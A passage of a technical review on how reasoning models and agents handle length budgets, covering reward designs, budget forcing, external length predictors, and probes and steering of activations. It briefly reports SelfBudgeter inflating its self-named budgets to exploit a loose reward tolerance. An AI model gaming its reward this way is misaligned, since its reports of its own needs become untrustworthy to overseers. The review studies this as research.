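An agent that works over several turns has to divide one budget among them. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to do this. Most of the experiments used AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. The budget limited either tokens, calls to the apps or turns, and they trained a separate model for each. The text at every turn included the total budget and the amount left.

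One model received all this information but was rewarded only for success. Its resource use hardly changed with the stated budget, so a countdown in the text has little effect unless the training reward depends on the budget. Models whose reward did depend on it used more resources when the budget was larger and when the task was harder, except that the number of app calls depended mostly on difficulty.

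The comparison of rewards is relevant to how training should treat a limit. The last column shows how many percentage points, on average, each reward fell short of the best success rate that any method achieved within a given budget.

| Reward | What happens when the agent overspends | Distance from best |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | The attempt stops and counts as a failure unless already successful | 7.56 |
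| Gate | The attempt continues but scores 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | The attempt continues but scores −1 | 6.00 |
| Dual | The attempt continues, with a charge for overspending and another for its size | 2.92 |

Trunc and Gate both reward only success within the budget. Gate keeps the text beyond the budget in the update, so training can discourage what the agent did there, while Trunc removes that text. This suggests that plain truncation discards useful information about overrunning, although it saves computing time. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally complied best with the budget but succeeded less often than those trained with Gate. Lamb and colleagues suspect that the agent became hesitant near its limit. They used one random seed in each setting, so small differences between the rewards may be due to chance.

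Some agents also changed their method to suit the budget. Agents trained with Gate, Dual or a similar reward made about 1.9 app calls per turn when they had 10 turns, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The agent rewarded only for success made about one call per turn at every budget, although the prompt advised all the agents to combine calls. These averages cover only attempts that ended within budget, and attempts that combine calls are more likely to end within a tight budget. This selection could explain part of the increase, but the contrast with the agent rewarded only for success must come from training.

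The budget-trained agents also did better than the untrained models at budgets they had not seen, on harder AppWorld tasks and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. They had evidently learned something more general than a typical length for each training budget. But they were still given the budget in the prompt, and it is easier to decide how to use a given budget than to work out how large it should be.

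### Models that name their own budget

Li and colleagues train a model, SelfBudgeter, to set its own token budget. The model is prompted to estimate how many tokens it will need, given the difficulty of the question, and it writes that number before its solution.

Li and colleagues first taught the model to predict the length of its solution before writing it. They collected correct answers to 3,000 problems from the original model and 630 from DeepSeek-R1, put each answer's token count in front of it, and fine-tuned the model on these examples.

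Reinforcement learning then changed what the number was for. Let $b$ be the budget the model names and $\ell$ the length of its solution. If $\ell$ is within a tolerance $\alpha b$ of the budget, a right answer scores

$$0.5 + 0.25\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,|\ell - (1-\alpha)b|}{2\alpha b}\right)$$

A correct answer scores 0.5 if its length is outside the tolerance. Within the tolerance, the score is highest, at 1, at the short end of the range. Wrong answers score between −0.5 and 0, and they score highest at the long end. The model loses another 0.4 if the original model solved the problem correctly and the named budget is longer than that model's response. If the original model's response was wrong, any budget is acceptable.

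A correct answer whose length exactly equals the named budget scores 0.75 at any tolerance, so an accurate forecast never gets the top score. With a tolerance of 50%, a model that expects to write 1,000 tokens does best to name 2,000. Li and colleagues saw this inflation in training. With a loose tolerance, the model first learned to match its budget to its response length, then inflated its budgets. With a tight tolerance, the budget quickly collapsed to the response length, and the model did not learn a good budgeting strategy. They solved this by steadily lowering the tolerance from 600% to 10%.

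The next table separates the parts of the reward for the 1.5B model. "Matching" is the reward for keeping to the named budget, and "cap" is the penalty for naming a budget that is too large.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.1%; 2,865 | 74.9%; 5,327 | 22.2%; 14,444 |
| Format and correctness only | 84.6%; 1,258 | 76.3%; 3,123 | 20.0%; 11,095 |
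| With matching | 82.9%; 2,151 | 78.0%; 3,109 | 15.6%; 4,672 |
| With cap | 84.3%; 1,263 | 76.7%; 2,983 | 21.1%; 7,263 |
| With both | 84.1%; 1,232 | 78.5%; 2,327 | 21.1%; 4,288 |

The full method is efficient, but there is little evidence that it makes the model better at judging difficulty. On GSM8K, nearly all the shortening occurred without any reward for length. The budget terms shortened responses mainly on AIME, so the ratio of AIME to GSM8K response length fell from 8.8 to 3.5. A 7B version shortened its responses by 45 to 51% on all three tests, which also looks like general shortening.

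### Forecast or target

A budget named by the model can be accurate for two reasons. It may be a forecast of the solution's length, or a target that the model sets first and then adjusts the solution to fit. SelfBudgeter's matching reward doesn't distinguish between them, because the model can reduce the mismatch by changing either the budget or the solution.

Replacing the number before the solution begins would show whether it works as a forecast or a target. If the model writes 2,000 and someone changes it to 1,000, the solution's length should stay the same if the number is purely a forecast, and roughly halve if it is a target. SelfBudgeter's design depends on the budget working as a target, since users can fill it in themselves to control the length. The model's own number appears in the same place in the text, so it very probably works as a target too. If so, the close match between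 budget and length is mostly evidence that the model follows a stated budget, which L1 had already demonstrated.

A target can still reflect knowledge, because choosing a sensible one requires some idea of how much work a problem takes. A model that named 500 tokens for every AIME problem would keep to its budgets but fail to solve the problems. However, the tolerance schedule, which sets how strictly the model must match its budget, had a large effect on SelfBudgeter's choices. With the tolerance fixed at 20%, it wrote 1,546 tokens on AIME 2025 and scored 10.0%, whereas with the gradual schedule it wrote 4,288 and scored 21.1%. If the model had been setting its budgets by the tokens it needed, changing the tolerance schedule should not have halved its accuracy.

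The cap is also a rough guide to need, because it comes from a single right answer, which may have been lucky.

A better test would compare each named budget with the model's measured chance of success at several lengths. If a budget reflects the tokens a problem needs, halving it should noticeably reduce accuracy on that problem, and doubling it should add little. The named budgets should also outperform the same numbers shuffled among problems of similar difficulty. If they don't, the model may have learned only that AIME problems need more tokens than grade-school ones.

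## Stopping or prolonging reasoning from outside

A stated budget works only if the model follows it. Software can instead control length directly, either by ending the thinking at a chosen point or by continuing it past where the model stopped. Neither method changes the model's weights, so anything they reveal about the model must come from earlier training.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*, along with s1-32B, which they fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from a Google Gemini model. They used no reinforcement learning.

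To shorten the reasoning, software counts the thinking tokens and, when the count reaches the limit, inserts the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model continues as if it had ended its own thinking and gives the best answer it has. To prolong the reasoning, the software discards the marker whenever the model produces it and can insert the word "Wait" instead. In one example, s1-32B had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After the inserted "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

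The team also tested whether stating a token budget would control the length of reasoning. They trained a version of the model with instructions such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens", each paired with reasoning that used between half and all of the stated budget. The table gives average thinking tokens and accuracy on the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

| Tokens allowed in the prompt | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
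|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used, instruction only | 7,939 | 7,158 | 8,263 | 7,108 | 7,500 |
| Accuracy, instruction only | 26.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Tokens used, with forced stop | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,031 | 5,664 | 6,330 |
| Accuracy, with forced stop | 3.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% |

A sixteenfold increase in the stated budget had no consistent effect on reasoning length. L1 later kept close to requested lengths after reinforcement learning that penalized misses, so Muennighoff and colleagues were too pessimistic in concluding that current models can't count tokens. Their model was trained to imitate 1,000 examples, which gives much less practice than reinforcement learning and doesn't penalize overruns.

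Coarser instructions didn't work well either. Another version, which had to count down its reasoning steps, used 123 steps when allowed 16 and 136 when allowed 256, and sometimes continued into negative numbers. When software enforced the count, the model wrote longer steps when allowed fewer, averaging 96 tokens per step with 16 steps and 56 with 256. Its answers also grew from 754 to 1,111 tokens, so some of the reasoning probably moved into the answer. Simply asking s1-32B to think for a short time increased its thinking on AIME from 6,109 tokens to 8,033.

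### Answers available before the end

A forced stop shows how often a model can already answer before it would have finished. As before, $F_1(t)$ is the probability that an attempt has ended right by length $t$, and $S(t)$ that it is still running. If software forces an answer from every attempt still running at $t$, total accuracy is

$$G(t) = F_1(t) + S(t)\,g(t)$$

where $g(t)$ is the share of those forced answers that are right. Counting cutoffs as failures amounts to setting $g(t)$ to zero.

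With a forced stop at 2,048 tokens, average thinking length was exactly 2,048, so all 30 attempts must have reached the limit. A training run with that limit on thinking would have scored them all as failures, yet nine of the forced answers were right. The answers were about 15 tokens each, which left no room for further reasoning. The model did no better under the same instruction when it used 7,158 tokens on average. With a stop at 1,024 tokens, only one forced answer was right. These are single attempts at 30 problems, so the exact numbers mean little, but a cutoff clearly can penalize attempts that already contain what the model needs to answer.

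*Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B on four tests. Each cell gives accuracy and average thinking length in tokens.

| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking skipped | 84.8% | 56.6% | 53.5% | 33.3% |
| Forced stop | 90.2%; 2,545 | 77.1%; 3,807 | 61.6%; 3,712 | 43.3%; 4,010 |
| Full thinking | 96.2%; 4,613 | 91.6%; 8,740 | 71.7%; 9,424 | 73.3%; 13,660 |

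On MATH-500, the model answered most problems correctly without any thinking, and the forced stop kept about half of the improvement from full thinking. On AIME it kept only a quarter, although the stop also came earlier relative to the model's usual thinking length. To skip the thinking, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. The model could still work through the problem in its answer, so the no-thinking results in the first row don't measure performance without reasoning.

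Forced answers probably understate what a model has worked out. In one geometry example, the stop at 1,000 tokens interrupted the reasoning in the middle of a number, and the text jumped to the final answer. With strict budgets, forced stops on MATH-500 sometimes gave worse results than skipping the thinking. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model having to guess when its reasoning is cut short.

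Researchers can measure how many tokens a model needs for a problem by forcing it to stop at several lengths, but this doesn't show whether the model has any estimate of that number. A model may have the right answer at 2,000 tokens and continue to 7,000 simply because it learned to check its work a lot.

Some unfinished attempts contain no answer to extract. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) studied how compressing a model's weights to about two bits each affects its reasoning. With a limit of 32K tokens, the original Qwen3-1.7B finished thinking in 99.2% of attempts on MATH-500 and scored 91.2%, so forced stops at that limit could add at most 0.8 points. One compressed version finished thinking in only 69.6% of attempts and scored 43.0%. Budget forcing narrowed the gap between compressed and original models but did not close it. Only 61.7% of this compressed version's finished attempts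 were right, so even if its forced answers had been right equally often, it would have stayed almost 30 points behind the original.

### Forcing a model to continue

Prolonging reasoning by suppressing the end-of-thinking marker up to six times raised s1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains flattened at six, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that too many suppressions can trap the model in repetitive loops. The evidence for adding "Wait" rather than another word after each suppression is weak. With two suppressions, "Wait" gave 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added text all gave 50.0%, a difference of one problem. Extra tokens alone don't seem to help, since suppressing the marker without adding text lowered MATH500 accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2%.

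Much longer continuations clearly lower accuracy, at least in small models. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's text. The smallest model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. All three models showed a similar rise and fall on all three mathematics tests. The researchers capped each model's thinking to get lengths below its normal one, so part of the rise comes from loosening the cap rather than from adding "Wait".

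They explain the pattern by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified account, answers follow a bell curve, and so does the reward around the right answer. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the two centres and $V$ the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2V}\right)$$

This is highest when $V = \Delta^2$. When the typical answer is wrong, more spread makes answers near the right one more likely up to that point and less likely beyond it. Ghosal and colleagues therefore regard the early gains as an illusion rather than better reasoning. To test this, they sampled several answers after each added "Wait" and found that the answers' entropy, a measure of spread, rose with continued thinking, and rose steeply where accuracy was falling.

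The entropy measurements are consistent with this account but don't establish it. Answers to a mathematics problem don't form a bell curve around the solution, and in the raspberry example the model corrected an identifiable mistake. It's also possible that "Wait" does harm because it usually precedes a correction, so inserting it makes the model more likely to change a correct solution.

The problem was prolonging a single attempt rather than using more computation. When Ghosal and colleagues spent the same 16K tokens on several independent attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy was up to 22% higher than with one prolonged attempt. The point where a model stops on its own is therefore some evidence that its line of reasoning is complete, though this doesn't require the model to forecast anything.

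### Where "Wait" comes from

"Wait" can prompt a model to recheck its reasoning only if the model has learned to associate the word with rechecking. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models and found that it mostly comes from training text. Reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever used "wait" produced 18 models whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of them still used the word fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning text.

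Reinforcement learning can then increase or remove the word "Wait", depending on the recipe. It rose from about 5 to 12.7 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and from 4.95 to 6.62 in MiMo, another open model. Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", then trained it with their own version of GRPO. The word fell from 7.52 occurrences per 1,000 tokens to none in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

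After the fine-tuning, 48.4% of responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, so training strongly favored shorter responses. But with a limit of 8,192, "Wait" still fell from 7.45 to below 0.01 occurrences per 1,000 tokens among finished responses. Kou and colleagues conclude that their recipe penalizes the word itself, not just the added length. When they used "Next" as the sentence opener instead, 12% of it remained after training. Much of the loss may therefore occur with any artificially added opener, although "Wait" disappeared more completely. This result comes from one recipe and one small model, and OLMo-3 and MiMo show that reinforcement learning doesn't penalize "Wait" in general.

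The word "wait" carries some information about errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partly written solutions, some with an arithmetic mistake added. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with a mistake and 25.4% of cases without one. This gives some support to the idea that an inserted "Wait" can lead a model away from a correct solution. It also means that counting "Wait"s can't show how much a model has learned about the work still to do.

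A word from the training text, such as "Wait", may not be the best signal for continuing. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, added a new token to the vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They started from the embedding of "Wait" and used GRPO, rewarding correct and properly formatted answers after one forced continuation. The table shows accuracy with no forcing, then with up to three continuations using "Wait", then with the learned token.

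| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 78.1%, 80.1%, 83.7% | 79.9%, 81.2%, 82.5% | 23.9%, 23.9%, 24.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 88.8%, 91.7%, 94.9% | 89.4%, 92.2%, 92.9% | 46.1%, 47.2%, 46.8% |
| Llama, 8B | 78.4%, 84.9%, 93.8% | 79.6%, 86.0%, 90.0% | 35.7%, 38.4%, 41.3% |

The learned token helped most on easy problems. On AIME, the two Qwen models gained almost nothing, probably because many attempts reached the 9,216-token limit before ending on their own, so they couldn't be prolonged. Better formatting accounts for some of the apparent benefit. The 1.5B model gained almost 15 points on GSM8K when a program accepted only answers in the required format, but only 5.6 points when a second model also graded the answers the program couldn't read.

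### A predictor outside the solver

Budget forcing ignores what the model is writing when the limit arrives. Li, Zhao and colleagues designed budget guidance to bring the reasoning to an end more gradually. A separate predictor estimates how many thinking tokens remain, and software uses the estimate to adjust the solver's token probabilities. If $\bar{l}$ is the budget, $t$ the current position and $L_t$ the remaining length, each candidate token $y$ gets a new probability:

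$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p(y)\,\Pr(L_t \le \bar{l} - t \mid y)$$

The first factor is the solver's probability for the token. The second is the predictor's estimated chance that the thinking will end within budget if the solver writes that token next.

Suppose the solver would begin a new paragraph with "Wait" 60% of the time and "Therefore" 40% of the time. The predictor estimates a 20% chance of finishing within budget after "Wait" and 80% after "Therefore". Multiplying each pair gives 12% and 32%, which rescale to 27% for "Wait" and 73% for "Therefore". With a larger budget, both chances of finishing would be close to 100%, and the solver's original probabilities would hardly change. The software makes this adjustment only at the start of each paragraph, which adds 0.6% to the running time of a 7B model.

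The predictor is built on BERT-base, a small language model, and reads the solver's hidden states (the activations in all its layers) at the latest token. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained it on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems. They cut each solution at many points and had the predictor estimate the length of the rest. It outputs a probability distribution over the possible remaining lengths.

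Setting a token budget without a hard limit worked better than forcing the model to stop. Qwen3-8B scored 93.0% on MATH-500 with an average of 2,062 thinking tokens, compared with 90.2% and 2,545 under forced stops. On AIME 2024, it solved two more problems with about the same number of tokens. At least 75% of MATH-500 responses stayed within budget. In one example, a budget of 300 tokens produced a plain 260-token solution, while a budget of 600 produced a 602-token solution that included "Hmm", "Wait" and double-checking.

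The predictor's estimate at the first thinking token rose with problem difficulty, both on MATH-500 and on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, although the training data contained only mathematics. Nobody had labelled the problems by difficulty, but the predictor could learn it because harder problems tend to have longer solutions. The estimate also rose when the prompt encouraged long reasoning, so it reflects more than difficulty.

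The predictor was trained on the actual lengths of solutions, which could have been shorter, so its estimate doesn't measure how many tokens a problem needs. The estimate also may not be specific to the solver. The training solutions all came from DeepSeek-R1, yet the predictor worked for Qwen3-8B, and a general estimate of how long such reasoning runs would be enough to explain this. The solver's hidden states must contain information related to length, but the predictor is a trained network with many layers and may compute much of the estimate itself.

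### How the estimate could move into the solver

Budget guidance separates the solver from the component that decides how long it should work, as some AI safety proposals would require. The solver responds to altered token choices as it writes, but these choices do not change its weights unless developers later train it on the outputs.

Fine-tuning on steered outputs would teach the solver to reproduce the predictor's influence. In the example above, "Therefore" would appear in 73% of such places in the training text, and the solver would learn to prefer it without help. The solver might learn only to write "Wait" less often everywhere. But the predictor's effect varies with the problem and the stage of the solution, and the solver already has the hidden states the predictor used. Training it to match the steered text closely would therefore reward it for making a similar estimate internally.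 Researchers could check for this by removing the predictor after training and comparing the solver's output lengths on new problems with the predictor's estimates. To rule out general shortening, they would also need a second solver trained on equally short outputs produced without a predictor.

Reinforcement learning on forced answers would instead reward having an answer ready when the stop comes, and would give the model little reason to end its own thinking. In the earlier group of eight attempts, the limit of 8,000 tokens cut off an attempt that needed 9,000. If software forced answers at 8,000 and that attempt already had the right one, four of the eight would score 1, and its advantage would be +1.00, the same as without a limit, instead of −0.77. The model could learn to have an answer ready by 8,000 tokens if the stop always came then, but if the stop came at random, the better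 strategy would be to find a provisional answer early and improve it. Neither strategy requires the model to know how many tokens a problem needs.

If the training code treats the marker inserted to end thinking as the model's own token, each successful forced answer makes the model more likely to stop thinking at similar points. Developers can leave the marker out of the training update, but the tokens before it still receive credit for the answer.

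Ringel and colleagues come closest to this kind of training, since their reward depended on answers after forced continuations. But they trained only one token's embedding, which affects the model only when software inserts that token. A single fixed embedding can't store a separate estimate for each problem. Training all the weights on the same outputs would remove that restriction. Developers who don't want a solver to learn its limits would therefore have to keep steered and truncated responses out of its later training data, including any they collect from ordinary use.

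## What activations reveal about output length

Budget guidance estimates remaining length with a trained network of many layers, which may do much of the estimating itself. Researchers use a simpler tool, the linear probe, to find out what a solver's own activations contain. Several teams have found information about output length inside language models this way, in some cases before the model writes its first token. It is less clear what this information represents and whether the models use it.

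### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations at that position. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

$$\hat{r} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ the constant and $\hat{r}$ the predicted number of tokens. Researchers sample many responses, record the activations and true length of each, and choose the $w$ and $b$ that make the predictions most accurate. They then test the probe on other responses. The model's own weights stay frozen.

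The probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't work out a length in several steps. If it predicts length well, the activations must already contain that information in a simple form. The probe's weights also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the predicted length.

However, a probe picks up anything that correlates with length. Suppose geometry problems take a model 3,000 tokens and arithmetic problems 300. A probe that detected only the topic would predict length quite well, even if the model had no estimate of length. The activations may also contain information that has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers address the first problem by comparing the probe with simpler predictors, and the second by changing the activations and observing the output.

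### Predictions from the prompt alone

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) probed three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets. Two were synthetic tasks in which the model counted up to a number or down from it. The other five ranged from trivia questions to problems that require long reasoning.

Their first probe predicted the total length of the response from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For comparison, a baseline always predicted the median length of the test responses, which is the best possible constant guess. Each cell gives the probe's average error in tokens, then the baseline's.

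| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42; 59 | 115; 166 | 117; 204 | 142; 212 | 44; 58 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 80; 116 | 132; 194 | 135; 205 | 199; 273 | 111; 161 |
| Mistral-7B | 75; 85 | 132; 175 | 132; 196 | 165; 196 | Not run |

On these natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's. It did much better on the counting tasks, where the prompt practically fixes the length. When Llama counted down, for example, the probe's error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the baseline.

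Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model writes responses of different lengths to the same prompt. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten responses from Llama to each GSM8K problem and found that a response typically differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens. A predictor given only the prompt can hardly do better. The probe lowers the error from the baseline's 59 tokens to 42, which is 69% of the way to this floor.

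They also checked how much of this a simple regression could predict from only the prompt's length and the words in it. Its error was 50.5 tokens, which achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the baseline. Much of what the probe found on GSM8K may therefore only reflect the kind of question asked. The other half of the improvement must come from something that word counts miss, but a better program reading the same text might recover some of that too. The researchers ran this check on only one model and one dataset.

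In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six reasoning models, which the previous three models were not. Four were versions of Qwen, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and one was a version of Llama. These five had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's text. The sixth was QwQ-32B. The probe used the activations at the marker that opens the thinking, before the model had generated any reasoning. On problems from MATH, its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the actual number of thinking tokens, and they improved in deeper layers.

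Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan how much to reason before they start. The correlation of 0.8 is high, but MATH problems are divided into five levels of difficulty, and all these models write more on the harder levels. A probe that accurately detected only difficulty would therefore also produce a high correlation. One could test for this by fitting the probe to problems of a single level and checking how well it still predicts which of them will take longest.

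On a set of 100 everyday questions, the probe predicted much longer reasoning when an attacker had altered the question to make the model think for too long. Its predictions therefore depended on more than the difficulty of the original question, although the probe could have detected the altered text itself.

### Predictions during the response

A prediction made from the prompt can't account for later events, such as a mistake the model has to correct. Merzouk and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to the activations at every token of the response, to predict how many tokens were left. They compared it with a countdown, which takes the first probe's prediction and subtracts one for each token written. If the second probe does better than the countdown, the activations must contain information about length that was missing at the end of the prompt.

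These are the average errors for Llama, in tokens:

| Predictor | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70 | 151 | 172 | 188 | 61 |
| Countdown from the prompt | 44 | 123 | 123 | 129 | 61 |
| Probe at every token | 37 | 110 | 124 | 131 | 50 |

Across the three models, the second probe was more accurate than the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and more accurate than the countdown by over a token in 13. On Llama and Olmo, it did not improve on the countdown for MMLU-Pro or OpenThoughts. The OpenThoughts result is disappointing because that dataset contains the kind of long reasoning where one would most hope to see a revised estimate. On Mistral, the probe did improve on the countdown for OpenThoughts, reducing the error from 158 tokens to 134.

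As a further control, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to GSM8K data after shuffling the remaining lengths within each response. Its error was 67.6 tokens, close to the median's 70.2, while the real probe's error in the same run was 34.5. The real probe must therefore distinguish early positions from late ones rather than rely on the overall length of each response. The signal also appeared in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, where the probe's error on GSM8K was 0.38 times the baseline's.

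Probes that predict a model's remaining output length transfer only partly between datasets. Probes fitted to one natural-language dataset predicted length on another dataset better than always guessing that dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases, but probes fitted to counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. In one of the natural-language failures, a probe fitted to OpenThoughts on Llama had an error of 108 tokens on GSM8K, where guessing the median gives 70. A single general estimate of remaining length should work across datasets, so each probe probably combines some general information about length with features that matter only in its own dataset.

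### Progress through long reasoning

The responses in that study ended within 1,024 tokens, but a reasoning model may write many times as much. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) studied longer responses by sampling solutions to about 25,000 mathematics problems from three reasoning models. They divided each solution into ten equal parts and trained a probe to predict which part each token came from. The training solutions had up to 16,000 tokens, and they tested the probe on other solutions within that limit and on longer ones.

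The next table shows results for the best-performing layer, which is roughly in the middle of each model. Each cell gives the share of tokens that the probe assigned correctly, then the average error in tenths of the solution.

| Model | Up to 16,000 tokens | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 30.7%; 1.57 | 13.1%; 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1%; 1.43 | 25.2%; 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9%; 1.09 | 21.2%; 2.02 |

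Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. On the shorter solutions, the probes were right about three times as often and usually missed by between one and two tenths. On the longer solutions, all three did worse. DeepScaleR's probe did worst, missing by more on average than the 2.5 tenths expected from always choosing a middle part.

This is most likely because the probes rely partly on how much text there already is. A token at position 15,000 is always near the end in solutions of up to 16,000 tokens, but only halfway through a solution of 30,000. A probe that estimates remaining length from position and a typical total would therefore work well on the shorter solutions and be badly wrong on the longer one. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that position and expected length could account for part of their result. The probe may be detecting the number of tokens used so far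 more than the number remaining.

They also fine-tuned the three models to report their progress as a percentage after each stretch of reasoning, and hid some earlier reports at random during training to stop the models from simply counting them. On mathematics problems, the best model was off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with about 25 for always reporting 50%. It also did better than baselines that used only position and typical length, but errors generally grew with the length of the solution. Because the models were fine-tuned to make these reports, the results don't show what they could forecast without that training.

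### What happens at "Wait"

Unlike a countdown, which can only fall, a probe's prediction can rise if the activations change. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such rises where a model retracts something it has just written. The 7 to 8 billion parameter models rarely made mistakes on GSM8K, and Llama never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 responses, so the researchers used the smaller Qwen3-4B, which wrote "Wait" 55 times in 1,287 responses.

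The predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at those 55 "Wait" tokens, while it fell by 0.7 at comparable positions in other responses. The prediction rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the comparison tokens. No other kind of token in the responses produced a larger average rise.

In one response, the model had written what seemed to be its final answer, "25 years old", and the probe predicted that 7 tokens remained, when more than 800 did. The prediction rose to 71 at the paragraph break and to 277 at "Wait", then stayed roughly between 190 and 280 for the next few words. The early prediction seems to have been low because the text looked like a final answer, and it gave no sign that a correction was coming. The researchers chose this example from the responses with the largest errors, so it isn't typical, but all 55 cases of "Wait" occurred in the half of the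 responses where the probe was least accurate.

The rise could mean that the model's internal estimate changes when it finds more work to do. It could equally come from the word "Wait" itself. In the data used to fit the probe, "Wait" usually comes before a lot more text, so the probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever the activations show that word. The comparison tokens matched the "Wait" tokens in position and probe accuracy, but they were different words, so the test can't separate the two explanations, as the researchers note. Inserting "Wait" where there is nothing to correct would help, because an equally large rise there would come from the word.

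### Pushing activations along the direction

The probes show only that the activations contain information about length. To test whether this information can affect the output, Merzouk and colleagues used activation steering, adding a multiple of the probe's direction to Llama's activations at one layer, at every token, while the model solved GSM8K problems. At layer 24, responses averaged 227 tokens without steering, 155 when steered 8 units towards shorter responses, and 283 when steered 8 units towards longer ones. Weaker steering gave lengths in between. Steering by 12 units lowered the average to 111 tokens or raised it to 741, depending on the direction.

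The effect was less orderly at the other two layers. At layer 8, a small push towards longer responses made them shorter. At layer 16, the same push made 67% of responses reach the 1,024-token limit. The researchers tried three layers and then chose the layer and range that worked. They didn't measure whether steered answers were still correct, or try pushing in random directions. Random pushes might also change response length, so the result at layer 24 is weaker evidence about this direction than it first seems.

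Sheng and colleagues found their direction differently, by averaging the activations at the start of thinking over the easiest MATH problems and subtracting this average from the average for each of the four harder levels. The four differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction and were larger for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens each level took. They then added or subtracted a fraction of the average difference at every layer and every token.

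The method's effects on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, show its power and its limits. Each cell gives the average number of thinking tokens and the accuracy.

| Model | Subtracting 0.2 | Unchanged | Adding 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 1,022; 5.7% | 6,998; 33.9% | 8,380; 40.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 886; 15.4% | 6,366; 50.8% | 5,137; 50.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 266; 17.4% | 5,881; 55.8% | 7,274; 54.3% |
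| QwQ-32B | 6,490; 48.4% | 8,088; 60.6% | 9,863; 55.9% |

Subtracting the direction shortened the thinking in every model, but in the three distilled models accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so subtracting it probably prevented many usable answers. Adding the direction lengthened the thinking in three models but shortened it in the 14B model. Moderate changes worked better and slightly raised accuracy on mathematics in several models. The 14B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 61.3% to 67.1%.

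Steering worked at least partly through the end-of-thinking marker. Adding the direction made the marker less likely, and subtracting it made the marker more likely, with much smaller effects on randomly chosen tokens. Changing the marker's score directly had a different result. In the 7B model, doubling the score cut the thinking from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92% to 56%. Sheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the marker carries out a plan made elsewhere. The result at least shows that the direction affects more than the decision to stop.

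The direction was built from easy and hard problems, so it may represent difficulty, which can lengthen a response even if the model has no estimate of length. The experiment also pushed the activations throughout the response, so it doesn't test whether a plan made at the start controls what follows. Pushing them only at the end of the prompt would test that better.

### Planning and counting

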